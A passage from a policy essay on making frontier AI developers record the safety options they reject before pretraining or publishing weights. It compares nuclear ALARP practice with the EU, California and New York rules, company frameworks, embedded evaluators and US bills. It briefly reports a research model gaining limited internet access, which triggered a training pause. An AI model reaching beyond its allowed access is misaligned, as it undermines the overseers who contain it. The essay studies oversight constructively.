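The company's safety document might then read: "Filtering would require us to pretrain again at a cost of £208m to prevent £4m of harm, which is grossly disproportionate. We have therefore applied unlearning, classifiers and access controls." Every figure would be correct, as with the £60m measure in the earlier ALARP example, but the company could have applied the filter for £8m a few months earlier.

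Under the railway rule on late costs, the company could not rely on the £208m if it could and should have considered filtering in time. *Deep Ignorance* came out in August 2025, so a developer that started pretraining in 2026 would struggle to claim it had never heard of filtering. It might still have had a good reason to reject filtering, such as poor results in its own small-scale tests. A record made before the run would show whether it had that reason at the time.

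### Where the comparison with reactors breaks down

Engineers finish a reactor's design before anyone pours the important concrete, but AI development is more continuous. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of its earlier model K3, so some of the choices that matter most for K3.1 Pro were already fixed when work on it began. Even pretraining may not follow a plan. Marin, an open research project at Stanford, had begun what is usually a final phase of training on its 8-billion-parameter model when the team found that they had more time. They returned to ordinary training, going from 4.78 trillion tokens to 11.1 trillion, then began another final phase as time ran short. The project's retrospective states that the phases "were not planned in advance".

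Developers also measure many capabilities only after training. A reactor designer can calculate in advance how hot the fuel will get, whereas an AI developer can often predict how well a model will predict text in general but cannot infer from this how much it will know about viruses. Casper and colleagues warn that a company may discover only at the end of a long training run that its data filter was ineffective. Preliminary tests can mislead too. Chen and colleagues compared six kinds of classifier on sample documents, and the one that scored best was too expensive to run on everything. When they used it to double-check documents flagged by a cheaper classifier, the resulting models did slightly better on the dangerous questions than models trained on unfiltered data.

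A record could allow for this by having two parts. *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* proposes such a format for statistical predictions, in which researchers answer some questions before training and the rest after training but before they see the test data. An AI developer could likewise record its data choices and expectations before pretraining. Then, before testing for dangerous capabilities, it could write down which results would make it retrain the model or keep the weights private.

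Developers also carry decisions over from one model to another. According to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), OpenAI reused the weapons-related data filters from GPT-4o for gpt-oss. Reusing a filter saves effort, as copying an approved reactor does, but OpenAI could screen GPT-4o's answers and withdraw the model, and neither protection was available for gpt-oss. A company that builds on someone else's published weights is worse off, because it may never learn what the original developer considered. ONR faces a similar difficulty with reactors designed abroad, though it can demand documents from the company that wants to sell one.

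There is also little relevant good practice to follow. Developers publish little about what they filter from training data, and a researcher quoted by Fortune called them "incredibly secretive". The developers of two biological models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, left certain viral data out of training, but *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes this safeguard's tamper resistance as untested before its own experiments. In nuclear regulation, a lack of good practice is a reason to expect more optioneering. The same reasoning should apply here, although the results will be less certain.

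These differences make it impractical to record every change to a model like a change to a reactor, but they matter much less for large commitments. A major pretraining run still has a start date, a budget, a fixed set of initial data and a large amount of reserved hardware. Marin changed its data during its run, but it could not undo the training on the first few trillion tokens. Publishing the weights also happens on a particular day. A company could write full records for these few decisions and keep a simpler log of everyday experiments.

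### Logs that developers have already kept

Meta showed in 2022 that a large team could keep such a log. According to Meta's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B*, the company published its development notes and a day-to-day training logbook when it released OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters. The logbook is 114 pages long and covers months of round-the-clock work by nine people, according to *Facebook Research's Metaseq Lab Notebook*.

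Meta's logbook was mainly about keeping the training run going. In a Hacker News discussion started by nharada, another reader noted the many hardware problems and that the team replaced parts of the training method during the run. That reader also noticed that Meta used no special software and added new entries at the top of a document. *OPT-175B*, an outsider's page of technical notes, uses the logbook to calculate that the training job was running only 51.7% to 58.9% of the time.

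These details would be awkward to include in a polished paper, which makes the logbook more believable. But none of these readers mentions a recorded choice between safety options, such as whether to remove dangerous material from the data. The log shows that engineers under pressure can write things down as they happen, though not whether they would be as frank about a safety measure they had rejected.

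Marin goes further by working in public. Kilaru and Hall (2025), in *Stanford's Marin foundation model*, describe it as an "open lab" that shares its code, data, experiments and training logs. Marin documents its work in real time, including mistakes, and opens a public discussion page (an "issue") on the code-sharing site GitHub for each experiment, so outsiders can comment before the team settles on an answer. While Marin was training a 32-billion-parameter model, sudden jumps appeared in the model's errors. Some outsiders told the team it was doomed, while others thought the jumps were acceptable. Marin included both views in its retrospective.

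Marin has also published a prediction before a major run, which committed it in advance much as registering a trial's main outcome commits researchers. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) reports that the team expected a 129-billion-parameter model to reach a loss of 2.252, where loss measures how badly a model predicts text. The finished model's loss was slightly lower.

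Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* links many experiments to an issue, a report of the results and a short conclusion. This is close to a decision record, but the listed choices are about things like how to divide text into tokens, how fast the model should learn and which architecture performs best. One conclusion reads "z-loss seems not harmful. We'll use it", where "harmful" means bad for training, not dangerous to people. The same format would work for a question such as "Should we remove virology papers?", with the options and the results of small tests listed underneath.

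Marin is an academic project with little reason to hide its methods, but a commercial developer would not want competitors reading its experiments. Such a developer could keep its log private and deposit only dated hashes. A public log of safety decisions could also help someone find the most dangerous papers if it explained in detail what a filter removes and why. O'Brien and colleagues published their code and models but withheld the filtered data for this kind of reason. A safety record for a frontier model would therefore probably need a confidential part, even at a developer as open as Marin.

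## What must AI developers already record and review?

The main AI laws in the European Union, California and New York require developers to explain some of their safety decisions, but mostly by the time they release a model. None of these laws requires developers to list the safety options they rejected, or to justify their training data, architecture or scale before pretraining, when those choices are still easy to change.

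The table compares these laws with SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way to comply with the EU AI Act.

| Law or code | In force from | Reasons | Rejected options | Timing | Outside inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Annex XI | August 2025 | For key design choices | Not required | By release | Regulators can ask for the documents |
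| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | August 2025 | For accepting the remaining risk | Not required | Lighter tests during development, full assessment before release | Regulators receive a report, and outside evaluators test many models |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | For changes to the company's safety framework | Not required | General framework in advance, report on each model by release | No audit, but the state receives summaries of some risks |
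| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | January 2027 | Much as in SB 53 | Not required | Much as in SB 53 | Oversight by a new state office |
| SB 1047 | Vetoed | Not for design choices | Not required | Safety protocol before initial training | Annual audit |

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires companies that put a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever they are based, to keep technical documentation and give it to regulators on request. Under Annex XI, the documentation must include "the key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made" (*AI Act Documents*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). The developer must also describe how it obtained and filtered its training data.

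This is closer to a decision record than anything in the American laws, but it doesn't cover the alternatives a developer rejected. For example, a developer that considered filtering virology papers out of its data and decided against it can explain the data it used without mentioning the filter, whereas a developer that applied the filter has to describe it.

The Act goes further for AI systems with high-risk uses, such as recruitment. The European Commission's *Annex 4* has the same phrase about rationale and assumptions, but adds decisions about "any possible trade-off" in the technical solutions a company adopts to meet the Act's requirements. It is hard to describe a trade-off without naming what the company gave up. But a frontier model doesn't need this documentation just because it is very capable.

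Developers can write the Annex XI rationale as late as the release date. The *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* includes a form with an entry for how and why the developer made its key design choices, with a recommended length of 200 words. DR-0147, the invented record for one cooling system, is longer than that. The resulting rationale will probably resemble the narrative that ONR accepts from companies with old foreign reactor designs, except that the AI developer's design is new and the developer could have recorded its reasons at the time.

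Companies that follow the Code must keep earlier versions of this documentation for ten years after release. A regulator could therefore see whether a company changed its reasons after releasing a model, but not whether it changed them before. Developers that publish a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the documentation requirement, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

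According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules applied to new models from 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now request information, demand access to a model or have it recalled, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. After four months of enforcement, it is too early to know how much explanation the Commission will accept as a "rationale".

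### The EU's safety code

The Code of Practice has a separate chapter for models with systemic risk. Under the Act, a model is presumed to be in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, described the chapter in 2025 as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, but Meta declined.

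A developer's first dated contact with the regulator can come before training starts. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, and in its guidelines the Commission expects developers to estimate the amount of computing before a large pretraining run. The notification gives the rough size of the planned run, but not the developer's reasons for choosing that size or that data.

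Under the Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), a developer then has to do several things:

- It writes a general safety framework, with criteria for deciding which risks are acceptable.
- It runs lighter tests during development at "trigger points" that it chooses itself, for example after a certain amount of training.
- It completes a full risk assessment before release, and proceeds only if it finds the risks acceptable.
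- It sends the regulator a report justifying that judgement, describing how it decided to proceed, and naming foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail.

The last item is equivalent to the "Reopen if" entry in DR-0147, and few other AI rules have one. But the developer is justifying the remaining risk of a finished model. It can show that this risk is acceptable without showing, as ALARP would require, that it could not reasonably have reduced the risk further.

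The trigger points could in principle help keep options open. If a developer tests a model halfway through pretraining and finds worrying knowledge of viruses, it can still change the second half of the data or go back to a saved copy. But it can't easily undo the first half, so the test is a poor substitute for comparing data filters before the run.

Signatories also have to keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessment and mitigation, and be able to justify their choice of methods. They don't have to keep this information in one place and may compile it when the regulator asks. That spares staff a lot of form-filling, and old messages and test results can be better evidence than a polished record, as the census case showed. But a summary compiled after a request is a new document, so the regulator should ask for the dated material it is based on.

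The chapter's examples of safety measures include filtering the training data, screening inputs and outputs, and giving users access in stages. An inspector could use them as a minimum list of options and ask why a developer left one out. As with ONR's relevant good practice, the list comes from outside the company, so the developer can't shorten it to suit its choice.

### California and New York

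California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, and its most demanding duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. By the time they release a new model, they must also publish a report summarising their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

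SB 53 also requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months. A summary may arrive well after staff have started using a new model, so it does little to influence the decision to allow that use.

A company that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version with its reasons. This makes undisclosed changes risky, but the company could still loosen a requirement, release a model the next day and explain the change four weeks later. If it redacts a published document, it must keep the full text for five years. Only the state's Attorney General can seek penalties, which are limited to $1 million per violation.

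In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's safety framework required for models with high cyber capability. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also work autonomously over long periods, and conceded that the wording was ambiguous. OpenAI may well have read it that way all along, but a note written before the release, stating how staff interpreted the rule and why the model fell outside it, would have been much better evidence of this than a reply to an accusation.

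New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents under SB 53, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter in some ways. It would have required developers to keep test results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests, and would have banned releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

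SB 1047 would have imposed duties much earlier, before a developer started training a covered model. The developer would first have needed a written safety protocol, protection against theft and a way to shut the model down completely. It would also have had to keep an unredacted copy of the protocol, with the dates of any revisions, and to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026.

The bill would have imposed its duty at the right time, but it would have required a different kind of document from a decision record. A developer could have written a thorough protocol for testing and shutting down its model without ever considering whether to filter the data. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill mainly over its scope, arguing that rules based on a model's size and cost could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. His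 objection suggests that computing power alone is a poor guide to which projects should have to record their reasons before training, but it is not an argument against recording them.

### Who decides at the companies

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a safety framework that goes beyond the law in places. The details change often. The table uses OpenAI's 2025 and 2026 documents, Anthropic's 2025 policy and its February 2026 revision, and Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework.

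| Company | Who decides | Main safety documents | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Leadership, on the advice of an internal safety group | Reports on capabilities and safeguards, and a justification for accepting the remaining risk | Before release, and during development for the most dangerous capabilities |
| Anthropic | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | Risk Reports covering its models | Every few months |
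| Google DeepMind | Internal governance bodies | Safety cases for models that reach a critical capability level | Before release, and before large-scale internal use if a model could greatly speed up AI research |

OpenAI separates advice from decisions, much as ONR separates the study report from the stakeholders' decision. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the result. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes the two documents the advisory group works from. A Capabilities Report assesses whether the model has crossed a dangerous threshold, and a Safeguards Report explains how the company will protect against misuse and check that the protection works.

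On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets SB 53 and the EU Code. In it, OpenAI commits to documenting why it considers a model's systemic risks acceptable and when that justification might no longer hold. It also sets the test scores that may indicate a dangerous capability before it runs the tests, which is like fixing the weights before scoring the options. However, OpenAI makes the final determination by "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, which leaves room to explain away an inconvenient score.

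Uncertainty can also lead a developer to be cautious. OpenAI has treated some models as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence that they had. A written record of the test results and the reasoning would show whether the company usually decides uncertain cases this way.

OpenAI has committed to deciding every six months whether to update the safety report on its most capable models. It may skip the update if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. This avoids wasted work, but if the new model is late, users may rely for longer on an old model whose safety report is out of date.

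The framework is also mostly about release. It applies to models that OpenAI has deployed to the public and "in some cases internally", and OpenAI says that risk assessment "may take place" during development. The framework's approach to harmful manipulation is still exploratory and relies largely on monitoring after release. OpenAI can still compare safety options before pretraining, but the framework gives its staff no standard document for doing so.

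Anthropic times its Risk Reports more by the calendar than by individual decisions. A scheduled report can consider several models together, so it can give a fuller picture than one written in the rush before a release. But the company makes important decisions between reports, and a report on the level of risk in July doesn't have to cover what the company could have done differently in March.

When Anthropic introduced these reports in February 2026, it also dropped an earlier commitment to stop training, whatever its competitors did, if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. It argued, perhaps correctly, that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. But the old commitment was effectively a hold point, and the new policy gives the company more freedom to decide each time whether to stop.

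### A standard that changed eight days before a release

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under the protections it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). These are meant for models that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 was that capable, but applied the protections as a precaution because it could not rule this out.

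One part of ASL-3 is a security standard for preventing theft of the model's weights. On 14 May, eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed this standard so that the company no longer had to be highly protected against "sophisticated insiders", meaning staff who have, or could get, access to systems that process the weights.

Anthropic presented this as a minor change of scope. It argued that the risks at this level did not depend much on such thefts, because an amateur trying to make a weapon is unlikely to have an accomplice inside Anthropic who can steal the model. Defending against trusted employees is also among the hardest problems in security, and effort spent on it could leave less for protecting against more likely attackers.

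Critics replied that the change might not be minor, since Anthropic had not said how many employees had this kind of access. Outside hackers often break in by taking over an employee's account, so a company poorly protected against its own staff may also be poorly protected against criminals. A thief might also want the weights for commercial reasons and then pass them on. The critics objected most to a company lowering a requirement just before it had to meet it.

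The journalist Garrison Lovely raised a related complaint in his newsletter, *Obsolete*. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define the next level, ASL-4, before it trained a model that needed ASL-3, but it dropped that promise when it revised the policy in October 2024. When Lovely asked about it, the company said the 2023 policy was out of date.

In May 2025, Anthropic published the new version with a date and listed the change, which was better than changing it silently because outsiders could compare the old and new texts. Its reasoning about amateurs is also plausible. But the timing raises the same doubt as when a manager adjusts the weights after seeing the scores. By 14 May, Anthropic must have known which model was coming and roughly how good its own security was. If the company had decided months earlier that insider theft was a poor use of its security effort, a memo dated then would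 support its account. If staff first raised the question when they found they could not meet the standard, the same argument would be a retrospective justification, even if it was correct.

OpenAI has said in advance that it may lower its requirements if another company releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions make an unexplained change less likely, but they would not prevent another case like Anthropic's because they don't require a delay between a change and a release that depends on it.

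### Pauses during development

Both companies interrupted or delayed training in the second half of 2026, which shows that they can stop work before release. OpenAI already had a related rule in its Preparedness Framework, which requires safeguards during development, regardless of release plans, once a model reaches the "Critical" level of a dangerous capability.

On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for good results. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives as background a security incident involving the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might be Critical for cybersecurity. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that level. With the right tools,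 Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

OpenAI acted on preliminary evidence, but that evidence came from a model that already existed, so it was too late to filter the model's pretraining data.

OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, this time stopping training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. During that pause it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The paper describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because new capabilities make AI models harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants.

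OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the company's move from proposals to procedures. OpenAI has introduced safety cases and requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

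The review before staff use is an improvement, but OpenAI's managers still decide whether a model passes. In nuclear terms, it is a company gate rather than a regulator's hold point. The review also comes too late to change the model's architecture.

Anthropic stopped earlier, without an incident to prompt it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the size of the risks depends on the choices of the people who build AI. He announced several voluntary steps, including a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in pretraining the company's next model. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the main purposes were to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend.

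Of the company measures here, this comes closest to a hold point before design options are ruled out. But in that passage Amodei says only that Anthropic wanted "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". He does not define the standard or mention any options for the model's design. If Anthropic wrote down in November what it would need to see before starting, reviewers could check the result in January. Otherwise, the company could start when it felt ready and call whatever it had achieved by then the higher standard.

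Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research that improves the capabilities of future models, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The company calls this an experiment and a small first step towards a speed limit on AI that builds better AI.

A wait gives staff time to test the model before it starts shaping its successors. Unlike a hold point, it ends automatically, so the research can begin on the fifteenth day even if staff have found nothing or haven't finished testing. Anthropic could make the wait much stronger by naming someone who must agree before it ends and writing down which findings would extend it.

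The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks all of this is far too little. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the group welcomes the essay but argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development and probably an agreement with China. Its model suggests that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. This is a fair criticism of the delay as a way to slow AI down, but the delay could still make the next model safer if Anthropic used the time to change decisions that pretraining would otherwise have fixed.

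### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outsiders mostly saw finished models and published reports. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. The six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk staff. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

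An evaluator who can read internal drafts and messages, or hear about them informally, might notice that a team chose its safeguard before comparing the alternatives, which testing the finished model could not reveal.

Anthropic can't veto METR's reports. It can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and details of model architecture, and METR may tell the public whether it thinks a redaction was justified. The architecture category is awkward because pretraining locks in the choice of architecture. If METR learned that Anthropic had rejected a safer design, it might be able to describe the problem only in general terms.

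Two METR reports from 5 November show both the value of access and its limits. METR prepared them under broader terms that let Anthropic redact any non-public information. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR disclosed this and listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing but have to trust METR's account of it, and METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

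In the other report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models were low as of 15 July. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating research. An outsider with only the public Risk Report would have struggled to make that judgement. Readers learned of it almost four months after 15 July, so it could help them hold Anthropic to account but came too late to affect what the company did that month.

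OpenAI has chosen a wider group of assessors with narrower tasks. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope, on subjects such as alignment, safeguards and monitoring. They publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Several specialists may spot technical problems that one team would miss. But an agreed scope, like the problem statement in an options study, limits the questions considered. An assessor asked to test the monitoring system may do it very well without ever asking whether OpenAI should have built a model that needed less monitoring.

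Evaluators' independence is also a problem. Anthropic says its evaluators should not hold equity in the company, and OpenAI's protocols cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. But both companies take part voluntarily and decide which evaluators to admit, so an evaluator that caused too much trouble might not be invited back.

Anthropic compares the METR team to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Those examiners work for an authority that can order a bank to change what it is doing. METR can publish its findings, but Anthropic can go ahead with its plans for pretraining in January even if METR's staff object.

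## Could decision records be required during frontier model development?

A government could fairly easily write a rule requiring decision records, but checking whether developers complied would be harder, and nobody knows whether the rule would make models safer. For example, a law telling developers to consider safety at every step would be easy to write, but compliance would be almost impossible to check. A requirement to date every document would probably achieve nothing, even though regulators could check it easily.

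### What others have proposed

In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) set out an internal audit that follows an AI system through development and ends before release. They borrowed the "design history file", which medical device manufacturers keep on how they developed each product. An AI company's file would collect documents from each stage of the audit, such as the risk analysis and test results, so that someone could later reconstruct the main decisions. The file resembles a register of decision records, but it contains only what people wrote down. If the team never compared data filters, the file can be complete without mentioning any such comparison. The auditors are also employees, who judge the product against the company's own principles.

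In 2022, Thomas Gilbert and colleagues proposed Reward Reports for reinforcement learning systems. The designers would state what they want the system to optimise, why they chose that goal and what they assumed, and would update the report as the system changed. Developers retrain models so often that a document with a history of changes suits them better than a report written once. But a Reward Report is mainly about the goal of training, so it might contain little about which data the company left out of pretraining.

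Toby Shevlane and colleagues argued in 2023 that before a frontier training run, developers should look for early signs of danger in weaker models and use what they find to decide whether and how to train. The timing is right, but the assessment concerns how dangerous the next model might be, so a company could do it well without ever comparing two ways of building that model.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) recommends that developers use risk assessment to argue to readers inside and outside the company that a system will be safe. It cites ALARP by name and would let a company deploy a system despite some remaining risk if reducing that risk further would be grossly disproportionate. A company would normally make this argument when deciding whether to deploy, so it would need earlier records to show why it had chosen its training data.

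*Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025) addresses the narrower decision of whether to introduce a complex model, such as a neural network, into safety-critical work. Before adopting the model, the dutyholder would estimate the harm expected from wrong or misused outputs and compare it with the benefits. This is workable when engineers know what job the model will do and have an established method to compare it with, but a developer about to pretrain a general-purpose model has neither a defined job for it nor such a method.

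*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable) as an established way to set limits on risk, but finds that AI companies usually rely on capability thresholds, which trigger safeguards once a model becomes capable enough. Many also use marginal risk, the risk a model adds to some baseline, and they choose different baselines. If each new model adds 5% to the total risk from the models already available, every developer can truthfully call its own addition small, but the total more than doubles after 15 releases. Under ALARP, each developer would also have to show what more it could have done to reduce risk.

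### A minimum rule

A rule could combine these ideas by requiring a few records, each made before a commitment and deposited outside the company. The version below is an illustration with invented deadlines.

| Decision that triggers a record | Options to cover | Deadline | Consent needed in the strong version? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting to pretrain a frontier model | Data filters, architecture and scale | Options 60 days before the run, choice before it starts | Yes |
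| Letting staff outside the test team use a model | Access limits, screening and monitoring | Before anyone gets access | No |
| Publishing a model's weights | Hosting only, waiting, or publishing a filtered model | 60 days before publication | Yes |
| Loosening a safety requirement that a coming model must meet | Keeping the requirement, or delaying the model | Before the change takes effect | No |

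The list leaves out releasing a model as a hosted service, because the company can withdraw the model and existing laws already require a report by the time of release. It also leaves out choices that engineers can easily undo. The last row covers cases like Anthropic's change to its security standard eight days before it released Claude Opus 4.

Each record would have the same kinds of entries as DR-0147, the invented record for the waste store. For pretraining, the developer would deposit the list of options while its small-scale tests were still running. An inspector could then see whether an option disappeared between the list and the final choice. A much earlier deadline might come before engineers knew what data they had, and a much later one would leave no time to test an option that a reviewer suggested.

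The developer would deposit a short summary and a hash of each numbered record with a regulator or an approved evaluator. The full record could stay in the company's building.

Inspectors would read every summary but compare only some of the full records with drafts, messages and test results. Suppose a developer files 12 records every year, one of which gives a false reason, and inspectors check three at random. They have a 25% chance of picking the false one in any year, and about a 58% chance (1 − 0.75³) of picking at least one within three years. Checking six a year raises the three-year chance to about 88%. These figures assume that inspectors recognise a false reason once they have the papers, which they won't always do. Records about pretraining and publishing weights are rare enough for inspectors to check all of them.

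Under a rule adapted from *Ermakov*, the regulator would give no weight to a reason that first appeared after the commitment, unless documents from the time supported it.

**Hold points.** In the strong version only, the developer could not start pretraining or publish the weights until the regulator agreed.

An inspector could check the records' dates and numbering, and whether they match the working papers. Establishing that the managers still had an open mind would be much harder.

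### Records alone, or records and consent

Under the light version, a company could record that it rejected a data filter because filtering would delay the run by three weeks, and nobody could stop it from starting the run. But the company could not later claim that it had tested the filter and found it useless, and its staff would have had to sign a record of the real reason. Some companies would probably reconsider at that point, though there is no evidence on how many.

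Many campaigners would find this too weak. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups told Senate leaders in September that transparency "will continue to fall short" without binding federal standards. They want the government, not the companies, to set those standards. Recording a reckless decision does not undo it, and the public may learn about it only after the harm has occurred.

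The strong version would let the regulator refuse, either because the record was incomplete or because the company had chosen the wrong option. A complete record would have an answer for every option on a published list and test results to support the main claims. Completeness is easier to check, but the work could turn into a paperwork exercise, as it did with the Nimrod. Judging the choice would offer more protection but require far more knowledge.

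Waiting for consent can also be expensive. Suppose the hardware for a run costs £1m a day even when idle, and the regulator needs 30 days to decide. A company that applies on the day the hardware becomes available loses £30m, but one that applies 30 days earlier loses nothing. The law should therefore give the regulator a deadline and stop companies from counting the cost of their own late applications against a safety measure. Deadlines for offshore design notifications already work roughly this way.

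Once a regulator has agreed to a training run, it also has a reason to defend that decision, and the developer can point to the regulator's consent if something goes wrong. Under the light version, the developer remains entirely responsible.

### What the bills in Congress could carry

According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), three serious bills on frontier AI are before the US Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None has become law. The table adds a bill from 2025 and shows where the minimum rule could fit in each bill, with or without changes.

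| Bill | Records before pretraining | Consent before pretraining | Consent before publishing weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Possibly by regulation | No, emergency orders only | No, emergency orders only |
| MONITOR Act | As part of a licence application | Needs an amendment | Probably, through the licence |
| SAFE AI Act | Possibly, through powers over development inputs | Possibly, through the same powers | The government could block release |
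| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Needs an amendment | Needs an amendment | Probably, through its approval process |

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the first version of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in July. It would require large developers to publish a safety framework and to hire an outside auditor each year with access to their records and staff. The largest developers would also need a licensed verifier, which would report at least every six months. But auditors can only examine records that exist, and the July version does not require developers to record the options they reject.

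There are two ways to fill that gap. First, a company could promise decision records in its framework. The auditor must report any material departure from the framework and the rationale for it, so a missing record could become an audit finding. Second, a new Under Secretary of Commerce could set minimum requirements for frameworks, and might be able to include decision records. Developers could challenge such a requirement, since the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office describes the rulemaking authority as "narrow".

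The July version's test of acceptable risk is weaker than ALARP because it only requires safeguards good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring £1bn of benefits and £300m of expected harm, and a £10m filter would prevent £200m of that harm. The model would pass the July test without the filter, but ALARP would require the developer to apply it because it costs far less than the harm it prevents.

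The bill's emergency orders could suspend development, internal use or release, but they would work poorly as routine hold points. The Commerce Secretary would have to find an imminent catastrophic risk, which would be difficult before anyone had trained the model. A final order would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. If the developer asked for a hearing, the government would have to justify the order, whereas a nuclear licensee has to make its own case for consent.

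The July version of Trahan's bill would have stopped states from imposing new duties on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic AI risks. Trahan has since revised the bill, which still has no binding federal safety standards. Hashim and colleagues report that none of the three current bills overrides stronger state laws. California could therefore add a decision-record requirement to SB 53 even if Congress passed one of these bills.

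Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. This review could be early enough to stop the publication of weights, but it is too late to affect pretraining. The law could still require the application to include the records the developer deposited before pretraining.

Hashim and colleagues consider the **SAFE AI Act** the strongest of the three. It would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal or external use. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, could also make companies set and keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow, or on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Computing power and data are inputs, so CAISI might be able to ask about a run before it starts. Asking which other scales and filters the company had considered would be a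 small extra step.

*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Rep. Jacobs' office, describes a bill whose sponsors have not settled the text. Don Beyer invites further comments in the release, so there is still time to propose a clause on decision records. His co-sponsor Celeste Maloy says developers should show they have "done their homework before those systems go into wide use". A records rule would set an earlier deadline, before pretraining. Most of the bill's measures would start only after 18 months, and developers could pretrain several more models in that time.

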